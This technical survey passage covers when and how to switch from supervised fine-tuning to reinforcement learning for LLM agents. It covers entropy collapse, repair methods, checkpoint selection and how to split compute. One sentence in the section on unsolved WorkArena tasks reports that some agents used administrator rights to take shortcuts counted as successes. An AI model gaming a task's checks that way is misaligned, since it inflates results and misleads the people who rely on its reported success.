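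Measuring pass@64 is often impractical for agents. Six checkpoints on 100 tasks require at least 38,400 episodes, as many as DeepSWE used in 75 of the 200 updates in its entire RL run. A trainer will usually have to use pass@16 and fewer checkpoints. Kang and colleagues studied only maths problems and GRPO, so nobody has established how well either predictor works for agents.

Related evidence comes from robots, whose actions also change what they see next. In *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), among robot policies with similar success on one attempt, those with higher pass@k at large k did better after RL. On some tasks, a much earlier checkpoint succeeded less often at first but overtook the others only when the RL budget was large enough. So the right checkpoint may depend on how much RL will follow.

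### What over-training does to a model

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 epochs, then gave both versions the same GRPO training.

| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT loss on the training data | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Success on MATH-500, one attempt | 15.2% | 15.8% |
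| Success on MATH-500, best of several attempts | 30.5% | 27.0% |
| Average score before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average score after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| Gain from RL | 7.9 | 4.9 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With only two options, an entropy of 0.184 would mean choosing the less likely one about 4.5% of the time, and 0.024 would mean about 0.4%. After 32 epochs, the model rarely sampled anything but its most likely continuation.

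Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that later RL can't improve the model as much. Long SFT had moved a small share of the weights very far from their original values, and RL did little to move them back. During RL, the over-trained model also had much larger gradients, the signals that determine each update, yet its weights changed less overall, possibly because the updates were in conflicting directions.

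Thirty-two epochs is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant and used no weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small. Most trainers lower the learning rate towards the end of SFT, which limits how far the weights drift. The experiment shows that over-training can reduce what RL achieves, but it is weak evidence about the difference between, say, two epochs and four.

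#### A code model at one to six epochs

Aphale and Liu (2026) tested a more realistic range in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 programming problems, saved five checkpoints, and trained each for 400 steps with the same GRPO variant, using three random seeds.

| SFT epochs | Entropy | pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | pass@10 after RL, 128 samples |
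|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the best score before RL had the worst score after it. Aphale and Liu attribute this to the same problem that stalls GRPO on hard tasks, which is that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. At a success rate below 8.3%, more than half of all groups of eight have identical rewards. The most heavily trained checkpoint started well above that rate, but in one of its runs, success had fallen to 8.5% by step 50 and to 2% by step 200, when about 85% of its groups had identical rewards.

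This explains why the model couldn't recover, but it explains less well why its success rate fell, since groups with identical rewards should leave a model unchanged. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum and weight decay caused the rest of the decline, but they didn't test this.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The highest pass@10 during RL differs by 33 points between the first and last checkpoints, but when pass@10 is measured with 128 samples per problem, the difference is only 4 points, or 9 between the best and worst checkpoints. By that measurement, RL lowered pass@10 from all five checkpoints. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which starting point holds up when RL goes badly than of which one benefits most when RL goes well.

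A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not have this difficulty. It solved 35–41% of the problems before RL, far above the level at which GRPO stalls, and its final score varied by only a few points with the length of SFT. A model whose success rate is well above that level can probably tolerate more SFT than one just above it.

#### Entropy as a warning sign

Aphale and Liu recommend checking entropy before RL and treating any checkpoint below 0.18 as risky. Their check takes a few seconds but measures entropy only at the first token of each answer. On the seed they used to set the threshold, it flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which had the best result in the larger test, and passed the 3.8-epoch checkpoint, which had one of the worst. Pass@64 was no more useful, since all five checkpoints scored between 90% and 93%.

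They also tried to raise the entropy of the over-trained model with label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability on every token in its vocabulary. Its success rate before RL rose to 60%, the highest in the study, but its best pass@10 during RL was 21%, the lowest. Spreading probability over random tokens doesn't bring back the lost solutions. Entropy is useful for spotting a model that has become too narrow, but it shouldn't be a target.

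### Repairing an over-trained model

Liu and colleagues propose a repair called Rejuvenation, for a trainer who has only an over-trained model and the base model it came from. It starts by averaging the weights of the two:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

With α at 0.5, each weight moves halfway back to its value before SFT.

The second part resets the neurons that contribute most to the model's overconfidence. The method runs both models on the same set of answers and picks out the tokens where their entropies differ most. For each of these tokens, it estimates how much each neuron raised the score of the token that came next, then restores the weights of the top 1% of neurons to the base model's values.

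Averaging produced most of the gain, raising the over-trained model's score after RL from 14.9 to 17.0, the same as the 2-epoch model's. The reset added another half a point. Before RL, the repaired model scored only 5.4, compared with 10.0 for the over-trained one, so anyone choosing between them by SFT score would have rejected the repaired model.

The repair also worked on the 2-epoch model, though with a trade-off. Its maths score fell from 20.0 to 18.9 after RL, while its score on general science and knowledge tests rose from 14.1 to 16.3.

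An agent might need more caution, because if the base model never succeeds at a task for lack of the command format, halving what it learned from the demonstrations could bring its success rate back to zero. The trainer should measure the repaired agent's success rate again before starting RL, and try a higher α if the agent has stopped succeeding.

### Mixed evidence from agents

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark on which CAFT was tested. The table gives success rates after RL.

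| Starting point for RL | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate SFT | 78.3% | 16.1% | 47.2% |
| Over-trained | 70.3% | 19.9% | 45.1% |
| Over-trained, then repaired | 77.0% | 17.5% | 47.3% |

Over-training lowered the Retail score by 8 points but came with a gain of almost 4 on Airline. Liu and colleagues write that the over-trained agent did worse on both and that the repair fixed both, which doesn't match these figures. The repair reversed most of the loss on Retail but also some of the gain on Airline. Without the scores before RL or any measure of how much results vary between training runs, it's hard to say whether the Airline difference is real.

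Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper effect in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. They used SFT to train a 30-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems over several turns with a Python tool, then started separate RL runs from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. Only the run from epoch 8 kept improving, and the other two collapsed.

After one epoch, the model had learned to call the tool but not to use it well. It repeated checks, looped and ran out of space before answering, and RL reinforced these habits. By epoch 8, its tool calls were producing useful results. At epoch 16, it scored even higher on a single attempt but had begun to copy quirks of its teacher, such as the teacher's answer length.

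The collapse after epoch 16 may have come from a mismatch in the RL software. RL systems usually generate attempts with one program and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. This difference was about five times larger at epoch 16 than at epoch 8. Better software might have prevented the collapse, so the result doesn't prove that the checkpoint itself was unusable.

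Eight epochs is also many more than the two that worked well in the maths and code experiments. Epoch counts aren't comparable between projects, because an epoch's effect depends on the learning rate, the dataset's size and how unfamiliar the task is. Faults in training software can also leave a model under-trained, whatever the nominal number of epochs. Two epochs is a reasonable first guess for a model that already knows the command format, but an agent learning a new way of working may need several more.

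### Changing SFT so that it prepares for RL

A trainer can change what the student learns from SFT instead of looking for the right moment to stop. The standard loss weights every token in a demonstration equally, including tokens the student would almost never produce on its own.

#### PEAR

Zhang and colleagues developed PEAR to give less weight to tokens that lead somewhere the student is unlikely to go. For each token in a demonstration, it compares how likely the rest of the demonstration is under the student, π_θ, and under the model that wrote it, π_β:

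$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}, \qquad L_{\text{PEAR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here y_t is the token at position t of a demonstration of T tokens. The discount γ, set to 0.999, reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. Training treats G_t as a fixed number, so the model can't lower its loss by changing these token weights.

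Suppose two tokens remain in the demonstration, and the teacher gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while the student gives them 0.1 and 0.2. Ignoring the discount, the current token gets a weight of 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03. The student learns little from this token because, in RL, the student would rarely continue the way the teacher did.

A product of thousands of per-token factors can become enormous or shrink to almost zero, so Zhang and colleagues limit each factor. Each later token can lower a token's weight by at most 8% or raise it by at most 35%. A token therefore loses most of its weight only if a long stretch of the text after it is unlikely under the student model.

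After the same GRPO training, PEAR raised average accuracy on maths benchmarks from 39% to 43% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 35% to 41% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The largest gain, from 14% to 39%, was for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason. The comparison doesn't include that model with RL but no SFT, so part of the gain may only reflect PEAR avoiding damage that standard SFT caused.

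Looking ahead to later tokens seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token only by its own probability ratio, the final result was worse than with standard SFT for three of four model sizes. The method also worked when they estimated the teacher's probabilities with a different model, which is useful because companies often don't release those probabilities.

None of these tests used an agent. An agent's demonstrations also contain text from the environment, which neither model generated, so the product would have to exclude that text.

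#### PriFT

PriFT is simpler because it doesn't need the teacher's probabilities. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, weight each token by how plausible it was to the student before SFT began. One version, PriFT-prob, uses that original probability as the weight:

$$L_{\text{PriFT-prob}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

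The other version, PriFT-mass, either keeps a token or ignores it. It adds up the original probabilities of the demonstrated token and all other tokens that are equally or less likely, and keeps the demonstrated token if the total is at least 50%. If four candidates had probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the method would keep the second (30 + 20 + 10 = 60%) but ignore the third (20 + 10 = 30%).

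An earlier method called DFT also weights tokens by probability, but takes it from the model as it trains. That creates a feedback loop, in which likely tokens get more weight and so become even more likely. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five maths benchmarks show the cost:

| SFT method | Success after SFT | Success after RL | pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.2% | 42.7% | 70.2% |
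| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7% | 46.2% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 47.7% | 67.6% |

DFT scored 13 points higher than standard SFT before RL but 3 points lower after it. Both versions of PriFT led before and after RL, although neither beat standard SFT on pass@16. PriFT requires running the original model once over the demonstrations, which adds about 17% to the computation for two epochs of SFT.

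*Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* supports the idea behind PriFT. It reports that most of the damage to a model's existing knowledge comes from tokens to which the model originally gave a low probability. But an agent may need those tokens. If a game accepts only "go to microwave 1" and the model would never have written that, PriFT will make it learn the command slowly or not at all. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues leave tasks that are unfamiliar to the model for future work. For an agent that has never succeeded, it is safer to start with standard SFT on a small set of demonstrations. PriFT makes more sense once the agent knows the format.

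#### Stopping when outputs are most varied

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, first kept the standard loss and tried stopping SFT when the model's outputs were most diverse. They measured diversity by entropy and by self-BLEU, a score for how many word sequences the model's answers share. On maths problems, checkpoints at peak diversity consistently did better after RL than those with the highest SFT scores. They then built this idea into the loss with a method called AESL, which limits how far individual tokens and phrases move from the base model. AESL did better still.

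Diversity is most useful for choosing between checkpoints that can already do the task. It can't be the only criterion, because a model that has barely started SFT may have the most varied outputs. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the least-trained checkpoint had the highest entropy, 0.281, but solved only 9.7% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt. Cheng and colleagues' run from epoch 1 shows what can happen when an agent starts RL before it has learned to use its tools.

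### Choosing among saved checkpoints

The procedure below spends few episodes on checkpoints that are clearly poor and saves the expensive test for two or three.

1. Save checkpoints after about a quarter, a half, one, two and four epochs, and keep the untrained model for comparison. If the learning rate falls to zero over the course of SFT, a checkpoint from the middle is not the same as a shorter run that finished properly. Train the most promising lengths again with their own schedule if the budget allows.
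2. Compute each checkpoint's loss on demonstrations kept out of SFT, and run four attempts at each of 100 tasks with the settings that RL will use. Drop any checkpoint that has both a lower success rate and a higher loss than another one. Also drop those that often loop, run out of turns or fail to use their tools.
3. For the best three, run 16 attempts at each of 200 tasks that had no demonstrations, and compare pass@16. At a pass@16 of about 70%, each estimate has a standard error of around three points, so a lead of less than nine points or so could be chance. Using the same tasks for every checkpoint narrows this.
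4. Measure entropy over the agent's own tokens in these episodes, leaving out text from the environment. Don't apply a fixed threshold from another model. If two checkpoints have a similar pass@16, prefer the one with higher entropy.
5. Start short RL runs from two or three checkpoints with identical settings. Include the leader on pass@16 and one earlier checkpoint. Researchers training web agents have branched RL off a single SFT run in a similar way. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, the final order was already visible an eighth of the way through RL. Trials of that length add an eighth to the cost of the full RL run with two checkpoints and a quarter with three, since the winning run can simply continue.
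6. Use the trials mainly to catch failures. Stop a run if its success rate falls steadily, its groups increasingly have identical rewards, or the agent stops using its tools. A sharp fall in entropy is a reason to look more closely, but Aphale and Liu's alarm, which goes off when entropy halves, missed one of their two worst checkpoints.
7. Among the runs that are still healthy, compare success on held-out tasks. Don't choose by the speed of improvement, because the fastest early learner may not finish first, as Kang and colleagues point out. If the results are close, take the earlier checkpoint for a long RL run and the more successful one for a short run.
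8. If every trial fails, check the RL settings first. Then try averaging the weights with the base model, or go back to SFT with fewer epochs or more varied demonstrations.

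## Dividing compute and tuning RL after a warm start

The best time to switch from SFT to RL depends on the compute budget as well as the state of the model, because each extra epoch of SFT uses compute that could have gone to RL. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for agents that operate websites over several turns. Starting RL after a moderate amount of SFT matched the best result of SFT alone with 45% less compute. By the paper's accounting, though, most of the compute for SFT goes to producing the demonstrations, so a team that already has them may save nothing.

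### Four ways to train a web agent

Vattikonda and colleagues had a teacher, Llama 3.3 70B, attempt the training tasks, then used SFT to train a student, Llama 3.1 8B, on the successful attempts. They saved checkpoints at regular intervals along one SFT run and started separate GRPO runs from them. They left out the KL penalty because it had slowed training in early experiments without improving the results.

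The experiments used two benchmarks, MiniWoB++ and WorkArena. MiniWoB++ consists of short tasks on a single web page, such as picking a date, which take two to five steps. WorkArena has 33 tasks in enterprise software, such as ordering a laptop or filling in a form, which take three to ten steps. Held-out goals are new instances of task types that the agent trained on, and held-out tasks are types it never trained on.

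| Model | MiniWoB++, held-out goals | MiniWoB++, held-out tasks | WorkArena, held-out goals | WorkArena, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| RL alone | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| SFT alone | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.7% | 64.3% | 42.1% | 55.7% |

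RL alone made no progress on WorkArena's held-out goals, where the untrained student rarely succeeded. After SFT, RL added 12 points on MiniWoB++ goals and 7 on WorkArena's. The student outperformed its teacher on MiniWoB++.

On WorkArena's held-out tasks, RL added only 2.4 points. Each of the two scores has a standard error of 2 points, so the true gain could easily be zero, and the test covers only seven task types. In a task-by-task comparison, Vattikonda and colleagues started from a student with four epochs of SFT and trained it to epoch 20 with either more SFT or RL. Both versions scored 31% on the seven held-out tasks. RL did better at creating user accounts (39% against 17%) but worse at three other tasks.

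With a second pair of models, Qwen2.5 72B and 7B, SFT followed by RL was again the best way to train the student on all four tests, reaching 65.0% on MiniWoB++ goals and 25.0% on WorkArena's held-out tasks. The RL stage used rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own successful attempts, because it was more stable than GRPO. The Qwen results therefore support having two stages but don't test GRPO.

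### What counts as compute

Vattikonda and colleagues measured compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations, and an exaFLOP is 10^18 of them. Let f be the cost of running a model on one token. Training on a token costs 4f in their formulas, so an epoch of each stage costs

$$F_{\text{SFT}} = N_{\text{demo}}\,(f_{70B} + 4f_{8B}), \qquad F_{\text{RL}} = 4N_{\text{train}}\,f_{8B} + N_{\text{test}}\,f_{8B}$$

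N_demo is the number of tokens in the demonstrations, N_train the number in the agent's own attempts, and N_test the number used for evaluation. Based on the sizes of the two Llama models, the teacher's f is about nine times the student's. If the student's f is one unit, a demonstration token therefore takes about 13 units of compute and an RL training token takes four. The teacher accounts for roughly 70% of the compute used in SFT.

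The teacher's failed attempts also use compute. On MiniWoB++ the teacher succeeds about 63% of the time, so it needs about 1.6 attempts for each demonstration, and on WorkArena it needs nearly three. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, reports discarding about half of its teacher's attempts. Vattikonda and colleagues state that they counted the discarded attempts toward SFT compute. But their formulas use a single token count for both generating demonstrations and training on them, so it's unclear how they included the failures.

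Comparing methods by FLOPs can also give a different result from comparing them by processor time. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* compares its short teacher continuations with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the student on the student's own attempts. Producing the continuations and training on them took as many FLOPs as six epochs of distillation, but only as many H100-hours as one epoch. Processors sit partly idle when attempts and updates have to take turns, as they often do in RL. Switching to RL early may therefore save less in rented processor hours than in FLOPs.

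### Early, but not immediately

On a graph of success against compute, SFT alone traces one curve, and each RL run branches off it at the checkpoint where it started. On MiniWoB++'s held-out tasks, SFT alone reached its best score after about 11 exaFLOPs. The best combination of SFT and RL reached the same score after about 6 exaFLOPs across both stages, which is about 45% less compute.

RL without any SFT uses no compute on demonstrations, but it never got past 43.5%. After some SFT, the student succeeds often enough that RL improves it faster than more SFT would for the same compute, so these early RL branches rise above the SFT curve. A late branch has already used a lot of compute on demonstrations that added little, so it needs more total compute to reach a given score.

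In their conference abstract, Vattikonda and colleagues recommend spending a third of the compute on teacher demonstrations and the rest on RL, based on 240 configurations. With a budget of 6 exaFLOPs, demonstrations would get 2. The later version, based on 1,370 configurations, gives no fraction. A third is a reasonable first guess for a similar web agent, but it would be unwise to apply it to a different teacher or environment.

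The size of the saving depends on whether the team has to generate the demonstrations. If it already has them, SFT uses only the student's 4f per token, and reaching the peak score of SFT alone would take about 3.3 exaFLOPs instead of 11. If 2 of the 6 exaFLOPs in the combined run went to SFT, that run would still take about 4.6, because RL would need as much compute as before. This team would therefore use less compute to reach that score with SFT alone, and the reason to add RL would be the higher final score.

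The saving is also small in absolute terms. An H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed performs 5 exaFLOPs in about three and a half hours. The search over 1,370 configurations must have used far more compute than any single run could save, so it saves compute overall only if other teams can reuse its findings.

#### The selected runs

The scores come from unusually good runs. Vattikonda and colleagues branched RL from an SFT run in the top 10% by average success during training, and for each branch they averaged the best two of ten RL trials. If trial scores are normally distributed, the best two of ten average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that would be more than 6 points above the mean.

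They selected the RL trials this way to match how they selected the SFT run. This makes the comparison fairer, but the combined agent benefits from selection twice, once in each stage. They also chose which checkpoint to report by its success on held-out goals, so the scores on those goals are slightly inflated. A team that can do only one RL run should expect a gain of less than 12 points, and perhaps none on some attempts.

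### RL settings that depend on the amount of SFT

The 1,370 configurations were random combinations of ten RL settings. Vattikonda and colleagues compared the settings from three starting points: the untrained student, a checkpoint after 2.5 exaFLOPs of SFT, and another after 7.6. Changing one setting at a time would have been misleading, since a larger batch, for example, may need a different learning rate. They instead asked how well each value does when the other settings suit it, using a resampling method called the bootstrap:

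1. Draw a new collection of runs from the existing ones, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Give runs with a frequently tried value a lower chance, to make up for uneven coverage.
2. Find the best run in the collection and note which value of the setting it used. Also record the best score for every other value.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of draws that a value wins is its win rate, and the spread of its best scores gives a 95% interval.

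This table gives the preferred values.

| Setting | Untrained student | After 2.5 exaFLOPs of SFT | After 7.6 exaFLOPs of SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | On | Off | Off |
| Error messages | On | No benefit | No benefit |
| Subtracting the group's average reward | Off | On | On |
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | On | Little difference | Off |
| Importance ratios and clipping | Off | Off | On |
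| Discount rate | About 0.9 | About 0.9 or higher | About 0.5 |

The curriculum favours tasks that the student solves some of the time, so an untrained student wastes less effort on hopeless ones. After SFT, the student already handles the easy tasks, and Vattikonda and colleagues suspect that the curriculum then concentrates too much on hard ones. The student gets an error message when it takes an invalid action, and SFT removes many of these mistakes.

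The two parts of advantage scaling have different effects. One part subtracts the group's average reward. In this study a failure earned −1, so without that subtraction the student could learn to avoid what it had just tried even when every attempt in the group failed. Leaving out the subtraction probably helps an untrained student, because most of its groups contain only failures.

Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation strengthens the updates from lopsided groups. With rewards of 0 and 1, it triples the advantages in a group with one success in eight, but only doubles them in an evenly split group. This helps a weak agent because its rare successes count for more. A well-trained agent's lopsided groups more often contain a single failure, so the division enlarges the update from a failure that may have been bad luck.

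PPO uses importance ratios and clipping to limit the size of each update. Runs without this limit won every draw for the untrained and lightly trained students, while runs with it won 90% of draws after 7.6 exaFLOPs of SFT. Smaller updates seem to hold back a weak agent but protect a strong one.

The discount rate sets how much a final reward counts for earlier actions. On a five-step task, the first action gets 66% of the reward at a rate of 0.9, but only 6% at 0.5. A low rate might suit an agent that can already start the task well. The evidence for this is weak, though, because after heavy SFT, 0.5 was best in half the draws and 0.9 was best in 40%.

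The best values for other settings barely depended on the starting point. A sampling temperature of 0.25, a learning rate of 1e-6 and a batch size of 512 were generally good choices, and dropping groups whose rewards were all identical usually helped. Vattikonda and colleagues found that entropy fell sharply early in SFT and slowly after that, which may explain why some of the best settings change with the starting point.

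#### How much the win rates prove

Although the search was large, the win rates depend on very few runs. With equal weights, the best run appears in about 63% of the draws and wins each of them. A win rate of 70% may therefore come from one lucky run, while a rate of 90% or more means roughly that the best two or three runs shared the same setting. By that standard, the evidence for the change in importance ratios is fairly convincing, but the advice on error messages is closer to a guess.

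The compute curves may also exaggerate the advantage of switching early, because every branch used the same RL settings, with importance ratios off and division by the standard deviation on. Both choices suit an agent with little SFT but were poor for the heavily trained one, so better settings might have raised the late branches. Short RL trials with identical settings can mislead a trainer in the same way. When an early and a late checkpoint finish close together, it's worth rerunning both with the importance-ratio setting switched.

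Reusing attempts to save compute is also risky. Cheng and colleagues trained a maths agent that uses a Python tool, and training collapsed when they made four updates from each batch of attempts.

### Tasks that neither stage solved

The agents never solved 14 of WorkArena's 33 tasks under any split of the compute. Most of these tasks involve filtering or sorting a list. The teacher failed nearly all of them too, so the student had no successful demonstrations to imitate and then no successes of its own for RL to reinforce.

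Ordering a developer laptop was one of a few exceptions. The teacher scored zero on it, but the student reached about 25% with either more SFT or RL. The student probably learned the steps from demonstrations of ordering other devices. None of the tasks that the teacher could do resembled filtering a list that closely.

On two sorting tasks, the untrained student, the trained students and the teacher all succeeded about 25% of the time, perhaps because one instance in four needs almost no work. A trainer who looked only at the average success rate might think RL could improve it, even though training had not changed it.

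For tasks like these, changing the split between SFT and RL wastes compute. The money is better spent on a stronger teacher, a few human demonstrations or easier versions of the task. The trainer can easily find these tasks by listing the ones on which both the teacher and the student score zero. The list needs checking by hand, because some WorkArena agents used their administrator rights to take shortcuts that counted as successes.

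### Whether later work agrees

Work from 2026 generally supports some SFT before RL but does not agree on how much compute SFT should get. Most agent projects report the resources they used without testing other splits. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter search agent, and *Agent-Omit* (2026) covers agents in five environments. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) reports the resources used for two agents on ALFWorld, including those used to collect 5,120 teacher episodes before filtering. For comparison, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the resources used for a short training run on maths.

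| Project | SFT | RL | SFT's share | Includes the teacher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-Omit* | about 1 hour | 16–36 hours | 3–6% | No |
| *Glasseek* | 240 GPU-hours | 1,536 GPU-hours | 14% | No |
| *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, 1.7 billion | 13.4 GPU-hours | 14.1 GPU-hours | 49% | Yes |
| *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, 4 billion | 15.7 GPU-hours | 15.7 GPU-hours | 50% | Yes |
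| *SFT-then-RL*, maths | 24.3 exaFLOPs | 12.0 exaFLOPs | 67% | No |

Much of the difference in SFT's share between the agent projects comes from whether the compute for teacher episodes is counted. Without the 10.9 GPU-hours of teacher episodes, SFT's share in the two ALFWorld runs would be 15% and 23%, not far from the search agent's 14%. With them, the warm start used more GPU-hours than running GRPO for the same number of steps, which took 22.2 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 29.6 for the larger. SFT can take a lot of compute even without teacher episodes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for a general-purpose model, puts its three epochs of SFT at 832 node-days, the largest use of compute it could account for.

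Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 889,000 maths solutions and started RL from different points in that training. For each starting point, they fitted a curve to the RL results to estimate the ceiling, the score RL would approach with unlimited compute. Switching after 70 exaFLOPs of SFT gave a ceiling of 80.7 points, while waiting until 698 exaFLOPs raised it to 84.0. They recommend continuing SFT until the loss on unseen examples is within 2% of its minimum.

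The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look because they had different goals. Ding and colleagues wanted the highest possible score, and used ten times as much SFT compute to gain 3.3 points. Vattikonda and colleagues wanted the best result from a small compute budget, and their graph ends at 25 exaFLOPs. Within roughly that budget, Ding and colleagues also found RL ahead, at about 71.5 points against 69.8 for SFT. SFT overtook RL only with much more compute. Ding and colleagues also used a huge set of existing solutions and didn't count the compute used to produce them, which makes long SFT look more efficient.

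*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical reasons for the split to vary. It models a simple learner that makes several yes-or-no decisions per episode. SFT corrects each decision, but sometimes with the wrong label. RL gives a reward only if every decision is right, so rewards are rare at first, as in the keycard game.

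In this model, SFT followed by RL beats either stage alone across the range of limited budgets. Noisier demonstrations and better pretraining both shift the best split towards RL. With pretraining fixed, a larger fine-tuning budget shifts it towards SFT, in line with the maths results. The directions of these shifts are more useful than the model's percentages, because the model assumes that an SFT episode uses as much compute as an RL one and leaves the demonstrations out of the budget. It also treats the decisions within an episode as independent, so an early mistake never leads the learner into an unfamiliar situation.

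Better starting models may well need less SFT, as the theory suggests. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) started from a model that had already been trained with RL and compared SFT alone with RL alone. On a multi-turn test of tool use, SFT lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%, while RL raised it to 59.5%. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the two were within a point of each other. Vattikonda and colleagues used student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that began WorkArena with success rates of 10% or less, so their split probably includes too much SFT for a strong modern model.

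Wang and colleagues mapped near-optimal regions for annotation budgets on single-answer tasks, but nobody has done the same for compute on agents. Until someone does, a trainer whose budget has to cover the demonstrations can start with about a third of the compute on SFT, counting the teacher's failed attempts, and compare that with half and twice that share. If the demonstrations are free, it makes sense to run SFT for longer before switching to RL.

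How the trainer spends the RL share can matter as much as its size. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran GRPO twice on an 8-billion-parameter model with the same compute but a different mix of environments, tasks and repeated attempts. The success rates differed by 14 points. They then varied one factor at a time and fitted a curve of the form

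$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the amount of one factor, and L_∞ is the loss that remains however much of it there is. For maths and code tasks with a Python tool, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts per task. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the reducible loss, compared with 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts. The order was the same for software, web and app-based agents, and with PPO as well as GRPO.

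Once each group of attempts at a task is large enough to contain both successes and failures, extra RL compute is better used on new websites, apps or code repositories than on more attempts at the same tasks. In fits by He and colleagues, the best way to use ten times the compute is to have 2.2 times as many environments but only 1.3 times as many attempts per task. The researchers didn't vary the amount of SFT, so it's unknown whether a longer warm start would change that balance.

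## Running the stages in sequence or mixing them

In the usual sequence, SFT ends before RL begins, so the trainer has to choose one moment to switch. Several teams have tried to avoid that choice by continuing to use demonstrations during RL. Most reported better results than SFT followed by RL, but software bugs had left the SFT models undertrained in several of those comparisons. Once researchers fixed the bugs, SFT followed by RL beat all five mixed methods they tested on maths. There is much less evidence on multi-turn agents, and some of it favours mixing while some favours the usual sequence.

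### Ways to use demonstrations during RL

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail. LUFFY avoids this by grouping seven of the model's attempts with one expert demonstration. If all seven attempts fail, the average reward is 0.125. The demonstration then gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, since LUFFY doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

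The demonstration may contain tokens that the model would almost never write. An ordinary importance ratio divides the model's probability for a token, π, by the expert's. The expert's probability is usually unknown, so these methods treat it as 1, and the update then weights the gradient of the token's log-probability by π. LUFFY replaces the ratio with π/(π + λ), which changes this weight to λπ/(π + λ)² and shifts weight towards unfamiliar tokens. With λ at 0.1, a token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of about 0.08 instead of 0.01, while a token at 90% gets 0.09 instead of 0.9.

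Four other methods bring in the demonstrations differently:

- ReLIFT alternates between the stages. It collects the problems that the model rarely solves during RL, fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of those problems, and goes back to RL.
- SRFT computes an SFT loss and an RL loss on every batch and uses the model's entropy to set the balance between them.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert solution and has it write the rest. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, SFT trains the beginning and RL trains the continuation. In the keycard game, some episodes would start with the keycard already in hand.
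- HPT decides problem by problem. It imitates the demonstration if every attempt fails and uses GRPO otherwise.

#### One loss with a changing weight

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, proposed a sixth method, CHORD, which adds the two losses together:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

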